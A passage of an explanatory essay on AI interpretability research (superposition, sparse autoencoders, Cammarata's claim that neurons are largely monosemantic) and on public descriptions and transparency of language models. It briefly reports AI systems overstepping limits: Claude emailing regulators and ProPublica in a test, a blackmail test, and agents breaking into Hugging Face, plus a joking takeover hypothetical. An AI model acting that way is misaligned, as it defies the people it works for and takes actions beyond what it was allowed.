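When only one concept is present, a cutoff of 0.5 always gives the right answer. When "dog" and "heart" occur together, the network wrongly detects an apple. Superposition therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons instead of two, many more directions can be almost at right angles to each other, so the concepts interfere much less. But each neuron then takes part in many concepts, so examining one neuron alone reveals little.

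A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this packing. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the original activations from the list. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features. Reducing the total activity pushes most features to zero for any given input. For the two neurons above, a good autoencoder would produce five numbers, of which usually only one is nonzero.

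A feature's label is only a guess until someone tests it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behavior that the label refers to. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How much the features cover

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs from such features and were satisfied with them on only about a quarter of prompts. That is impressive for a commercial model in 2025, but the method did not work well enough on most prompts.

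Part of the problem is imperfect reconstruction. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that if researchers replace a model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions usually become as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a calculation through several layers requires several such replacements. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao basically agreed. Nanda agreed too, though he thought the conversion to computing power was hard to get right and that the autoencoders might be useful anyway. Those figures are from 2024, but a list of labeled features can still leave out much of what a model does.

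Different autoencoders can also split the same activity into different features, according to research cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. If two sets of features both reconstruct the activations, researchers need another reason to say that the model uses one of them.

Researchers also got features that seemed interpretable when they trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The random network may preserve structure that is already in the text, or it may add such structure itself. So a feature that responds only to texts about dogs does not by itself show that training produced a representation of dogs. The researchers recommend comparing every such result with one from an untrained network. The experiments that changed Haiku's rhymes are better evidence, because the features had the predicted effect on what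 the model wrote.

Researchers were open about these difficulties. In January 2025, a large group from universities, nonprofits and companies published a long review of the field's unsolved problems. In March, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried using their features to recognize harmful requests, and a much simpler method had done better.

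In July 2026, Anthropic researchers, again including Gurnee, described an internal structure in Claude called the "J-space". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*, Claude cannot reason across several steps without it. Anthropic has compared it to the global workspace, a proposed system for sharing information among the parts of a brain. If this holds up, researchers have found something that matters to many tasks rather than one. But losing an ability when a part is removed shows only that the ability depends on that part. Jonas and Kording could also stop Donkey Kong by removing a transistor, and they did not learn from this how the game works.

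### The cat-and-car neuron

By 2026, many researchers had accepted that they could not study a network's neurons directly and first had to untangle them with a second network. Nick Cammarata had helped convince them. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, studied a Google image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and found the example that introduced superposition to the field. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which his employer Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, argues that he and Olah misread that example.

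Cammarata's best-known evidence is the neuron for cats and cars. He had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might have in common and noticed a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. He told MIT Technology Review that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they share.

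It is easy to find a V in a picture if one is looking for it, so the images that do *not* activate the neuron are important. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, these include a Doberman's face and a snail's shell. Round shapes push the neuron in the opposite direction. We could not predict any of this from a label such as "cats and cars".

The 2019 example was a different one. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs, to be stored there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it. He knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

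He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. He now blames flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by poor tools. When he trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had separate neurons for different cars. If superposition were the main response to a lack of space, the small ones should have mixed unrelated things.

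Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well think it combined two unrelated things.

This fits Hill's warning better than her conclusion. Researchers had named things, cats and cars, but the network had grouped them by something else. Cammarata says he often makes progress by asking how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali text. He thought this had to be an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and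 found "pr" there too. Another neuron tracks a feeling that people have no word for but understand immediately, the satisfaction of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative.

### What does 90% mean?

Each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has a positive and a negative pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4% of them.

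He attaches many caveats to these numbers. They depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which some people would count as one thing with related offshoots and others as three. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but these samples were small. He writes that he included a single score because early reviewers felt lost without one.

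The earlier figures were much lower. In 2023, Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The later audit used a different model, different tools and different criteria. The 70% figure is for the original model, but it may also partly reflect a more generous standard.

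An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. One observer whom thezvi quotes noticed that the most enthusiastic readers were OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, while researchers who do, including Gao, called the essay fine. Dean Ball of OpenAI was also enthusiastic, but wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong and that the field was "very far from being solved".

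Nanda found Cammarata's standard for a single meaning too loose and thought several of the essay's own examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. He also worried that people might understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, which could happen even if every label were right. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labels for individual neurons don't show which combinations matter, and even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

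*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports two harsher judgments. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center is harsher still about the field as a whole: by his estimate, people can explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

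Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right, even though they seem to conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose function people can name, while Hilton's figure covers everything that goes on inside a model, including how the parts work together. In arithmetic, for example, Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to some type of rule, but researchers still disagree about whether those neurons carry out one procedure. Neither Hilton's figure nor Cammarata's is a precise measurement. It is unclear what 0.01% of a model's workings would be, and Cammarata doesn't want people to rely too much on his score.

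Eliezer Yudkowsky, a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. Thezvi's impression is that the essay slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The book's standard for full understanding, which Deep Blue's engineers met, may partly explain why the change was small. Knowing that a neuron responds mainly to the *Titanic* does not let anyone predict what changing a number in a language model will do.

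### Testing the labels

Cammarata presented his essay as a working hypothesis. A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, rather than the model behind the 90% estimate. Cammarata is a co-author, and everyone on the paper lists Goodfire as their affiliation. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells products based on interpretability, and IBTimes UK reports a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. Because of that interest, it makes sense to look for independent checks, but the interest is no reason to dismiss the results.

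Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations can be ignored. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to judge a neuron mainly by its strongest activations. It also shows that strong responses mattered in this model, which answers Lindsay's concern that a neuron in a brain or artificial network can respond strongly to something without being important for processing it.

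They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
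- A model wrote new texts from the description, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is easy to pass, because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, the subject of one of the neurons. The simulation is a harder test, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, not just whether it fires. The new texts the researchers created are also good evidence, because nobody had used them to write the description. Tigges and colleagues still find that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their Colorado neuron has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

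Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it raises the score of "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of the neuron did not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

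They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This is relevant to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons, because facts may be spread over many places and impossible to shorten while the way a model retrieves them can still be understood.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the vector that passes from layer to layer but not in the neurons. Information has to be compressed more in the vector. GPT-3 has 4.7 million neurons (49,152 in each of 96 layers), and each adds its result to a vector of only 12,288 numbers. She also argues that packing concepts together everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers can interpret single neurons but still have to separate the concepts in the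 vector.

### How many neurons for one word?

The most direct challenge to the title of Cammarata's essay is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper.

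In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token rose.

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
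| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even a perfect one-line description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would not by itself explain why the model produced a particular token. The descriptions of the neurons behind that token would fill 286,000 lines, which would take more than three days to read at one line per second. This list would be far more useful than the raw activations, because a person or a program could search it for "deception" or "rabbit", but it would only record the neurons' contributions in words instead of numbers.

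inneratom-ai also questions whether the model in Goodfire's paper is typical. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among its experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested. When it included a part of that model that Goodfire had left untouched, the share of neurons needed rose from about 8% to between 12% and 18%, depending on the method. Nobody has reviewed these results, and the post was the group's first on the forum where it appeared. The group did not test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but says it will examine that next.

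Cammarata answers the problem of size by comparing a network to a jigsaw or crossword puzzle, in which every solved part limits what the rest can be. Larger models also have more specialized neurons, which he finds easier to recognize. He therefore suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out only the parts that people care about, such as deception. If understanding builds up like this, progress should speed up as researchers label more neurons, which others can check.

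### If Cammarata is right

If researchers can eventually explain why a model chose a word and predict what changing a neuron will do, the opacity claim will be false for that model. Amodei will no longer be able to write that nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it makes a certain mistake. Researchers already understand some of what happens inside these models, but if Hilton's estimate is anywhere near right, they are still far from understanding everything.

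This success would not make the reductive rebuttal correct. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah knew InceptionV1's operations, its objective and all its weights, and they concluded that it packed unrelated concepts together. In 2026, Cammarata concluded that it groups similar things, which he describes as nearly the opposite. The network had not changed, and it does the same multiplications whichever account is true. He changed his mind by looking at pictures again, retraining the network and watching its neurons grow.

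Ball compares the situation with the steam engine. Its builders knew that it ran on fire and water, but for a long time no one could explain why it worked. The explanation, thermodynamics, came from scientific study of the engines.

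## What do the slogans lead the public to believe?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults in the United States what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% chose the answer that it predicts words. The pollsters weighted the sample to represent the country and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points. They published their data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's blog, analyzes it.

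| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

Someone who picks one of four answers at random is right 25% of the time, so the public did about as well as chance. Regular users did no better, with 27% right and 44% choosing the database. Some people who chose the database may not be badly mistaken, because many chatbots could already search the web in 2025. The unflattering word "guessing" may also have put some people off the correct answer.

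The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write, and 39% chose the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for the systems to follow, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly right, since developers fine-tune models on example answers.

"It just predicts the next word" is a useful correction for people who imagine that a language model looks up answers in a database. A database either contains a person's birthday or doesn't, so it wouldn't give three different wrong dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Someone who knows that the model writes a likely continuation has a reason to check the date.

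"Just matrix multiplication" is much less useful to the public. Someone who thinks a language model searches a database or follows a script can easily believe that it does so by doing arithmetic. The phrase clearly rules out only one of the three wrong answers in the poll, that there is a person in the background.

How people interpret "nobody understands it" probably depends on how they think chatbots are made. Programmers would presumably understand rules they had written themselves, so someone who thinks a chatbot is made that way might conclude that the companies are lying, or that the program has started doing things on its own. The claim is less strange to someone who knows that training sets the weights.

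The blog post also reports that only half the public knows AI can make things up, but this figure comes from a question about the meaning of the word "hallucination". About 51% answered correctly, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it means that too many questions overwhelm the AI. Some people may well have caught a chatbot inventing a fact without knowing the technical term. People who don't use chatbots did slightly better than users, 52% to 49%, but the difference is within the poll's margin of error.

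### Would a different description change anyone's mind?

An experiment could show how these phrases affect people's beliefs. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. They would tell one group that a chatbot only predicts the next word, another that it only multiplies matrices, a third that nobody understands it, and the fourth nothing. They would then ask everyone how much they trust the chatbot's answers, what they think it can do and how dangerous they consider it. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups must come from the descriptions. The Searchlight poll didn't make this comparison, so it shows which mistakes are common but not which phrases cause or correct them.

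Some evidence links people's knowledge of AI to their attitudes toward it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and so has an interest in the result, found that Americans who scored high on AI knowledge were more skeptical of advanced AI and more strongly in favor of regulating it. Low scorers were also concerned but were more willing to rely on AI companies for guidance. People who claimed a lot of experience with AI, such as frequent users and self-described experts, had views similar to those of the low scorers. Learning how AI works may make people more skeptical, but differences in education or in what people read could also explain the result.

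Bender retells a famous anecdote that bears on whether a mechanical explanation stops people from treating a chatbot as a person. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. One rule turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Another responded to the word "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realize the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and psychologists were excited about using it to make therapy more widely available.

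Bender argues that people understand language by working out what its author must have meant, given what they believe about the author. They do this by reflex, so when a machine produces fluent text, they end up "imagining a mind that isn't there". If she is right, telling people that a chatbot predicts words may not have much effect, because they could believe it and still feel that someone is talking to them.

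ELIZA's rules were also a complete explanation of the program, so anyone who had read them could say why ELIZA gave a particular reply. Knowing that Claude predicts the next token isn't enough to explain why Claude gave a particular reply.

### Rarely false, still misleading

Kelsey Piper thinks the prediction slogan does harm, and in The Argument she calls the idea that AI only mimics or predicts words "highbrow misinformation". Joseph Heath coined the term for certain claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers. These claims are rarely false, and the text often includes the accurate version, but the framing leads most readers to the wrong conclusion.

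Piper mainly criticizes Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models do not think when they write, but make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. She says Harper keeps promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. The sentence about guesses can't support that rebuttal, because whether a program can do someone's job depends on how good the words it produces are.

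Piper gives the example of Claude modifying a video game for her while she wrote the article. When the game crashed, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error message was on her desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message and fixed the code.

However, she doesn't show that many readers draw the wrong conclusion, since her evidence is mostly Harper himself. She also says that his sentence is simply false about ChatGPT, which would make it ordinary misinformation rather than the highbrow kind. But the sentence is close to the truth as a description of the model's output.

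Piper instead suggests expecting Claude to do what a very smart and motivated person would do, which she thinks predicts its behavior better than anything else for almost all computer tasks. A commenter found this hyperbolic and asked whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book a trip. Her advice has also failed for simple questions, where thinking of the chatbot as a predictor of tokens was a better guide. A smart person can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and admits to not knowing a stranger's birthday, but several chatbots got one or both wrong.

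Defenders of the slogan consider it a necessary answer to hype. Bender argues that companies profit when people see models as thinking machines, and that claims about a model's "capabilities" extrapolate from a limited set of tests. A model may only be producing likely next words that the people testing it interpret as reasoning. She calls it "quite suspect" when promoters describe the source of these capabilities as mysterious, and she considers claims about capabilities unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance.

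Such a theory would have to describe at least part of the learned algorithm. By asking for one, Bender implies that "it outputs likely next words" isn't enough to explain the system.

Piper and Bender may also have different audiences in mind. Most of the 72% of Americans who chose another answer have probably not heard that language models predict the next token. The readers Piper worries about have heard it many times and may conclude too much from it.

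### What a company could disclose today

Salvaggio objects that the opacity claim makes AI products seem more mysterious than they are. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic's Claude processed information about a trial of an invented drug, Zenavex, and wrote emails to the government and the news site ProPublica about fraud in the trial. Salvaggio points out that the researchers had instructed Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even where that conflicted with normal procedures. Without that context, the emails sound as if Claude had a conscience. Anyone who reads the instructions will find the emails less surprising, even if they know nothing about the weights.

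Another example is Grok, which Elon Musk promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, it was a standard language model whose distinctive character came from a line in the system prompt, which is text that the software puts before a user's conversation. The line instructed the model to provide "truthful and based insights" ("based" is slang for unafraid of what others think) and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

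Salvaggio therefore distinguishes transparency from interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to find out how the weights produce an answer, which nobody fully knows. Transparency means publishing the system prompt, the training data, the criteria for assessing that data, and any changes the software makes to a user's text or to the reply. People at the company decided these things, so the company can report them. He recalls that earlier critics of "black boxes" wanted to know things such as what banks used to automate loan decisions, and cared little about the mathematics inside.

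Companies don't always hide such choices. Salvaggio knows that the blackmail test left Claude only two options because Anthropic disclosed this. But others share his suspicion. The forum post *When the black box problem becomes the default message* reports that in a 2026 talk, the social scientist Alondra Nelson argued that AI companies seem to deliberately blur the line between what nobody can know and what the companies know but withhold.

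The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* distinguishes both of these from a gap in literacy, where people need an expert to interpret the information. If the obstacle is secrecy, someone has to check the company's reasons for it. Companies often say that people would game a system if they knew its criteria, or that the criteria are trade secrets.

People can even assume that what is unknown about one AI system is also unknown about another. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar, told readers of her newsletter that researchers had mapped only 1% of Claude's features. She then wrote that 99% of the decision-making of an AI that rejects a job application is "unknowable". But the figure is about Claude. A hiring program may work quite differently, and an employer may be able to list the criteria the program uses. Even in Claude, a feature that nobody has mapped yet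 isn't unknowable. Applicants who believe that the reasons for a rejection are unknowable may not ask for them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Twenty of these are about training data. Another is whether the company has published the default system prompt for at least one channel through which it offers the model. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

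Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlap with the training data. Stanford CRFM's overview of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

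These results support Salvaggio. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training. It did not do so in 2025, although it almost certainly still knew how to measure both.

The trend is harder to interpret. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. Also, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results and warned readers to be careful with the comparison for the same reason.

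A company can also make a model easier to study without being transparent. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so researchers can search the models for neurons and features, but they scored only 32 and 26. A company could score 100 without understanding its model's learned algorithm, because none of the 100 indicators requires an explanation of how the weights produce an answer.

Disclosure can't replace interpretability. Betley and colleagues had all the data they used to fine-tune GPT-4o, and the result still surprised them. *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* argues that disclosure and technical explanation each need elements of the other, and warns that people can manipulate technical explanations used outside science. An outsider who has neither the weights nor the data is unlikely to notice such manipulation.

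### Four descriptions in a sentence

A good public description should be true and correct the most common mistakes. We can compare four that are already in circulation:

- The correct answer in the Searchlight poll is that a chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it learned.
- Piper suggests that chatbots interpret text and identify the response that will get "the highest approval from their creators".
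- The Axios column from June 2025 says that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work.
- In his newsletter, Salvaggio writes that people know why models write what they do, "it's the data", but don't know the precise mechanism.

| Description | Rules out a database or script | Covers post-training | Says what is known | Says what is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight poll | Yes | No | Yes | No |
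| Piper | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axios | No | No | No | Yes |
| Salvaggio | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Piper's sentence covers the training that makes a chatbot answer questions. But someone who believes chatbots use prewritten responses could think "identify the response" means choosing one from a list. The sentence also makes the training sound more successful than it is. Training pushes a model toward answers that score well, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face.

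The word "exactly" makes the Axios sentence true, but the sentence leaves out what the companies do know. A listener therefore can't tell whether the companies are unsure about a model's choice of words or about what they have built.

Salvaggio's version is the only one that covers both what is known about language models and what isn't. But the 45% who imagine a database may take "it's the data" as confirmation of that belief. Salvaggio's version is also too simple, because reinforcement learning rewards answers that were never in any training text.

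It might be better to say that a chatbot computes its answers word by word instead of looking them up, using a method it learned in training that researchers can only partly explain. Chatbots that search the web are a partial exception, because the software looks up pages first and the model then computes an answer from them. The description could also add that most companies in the transparency index know far more about the training than they have published.
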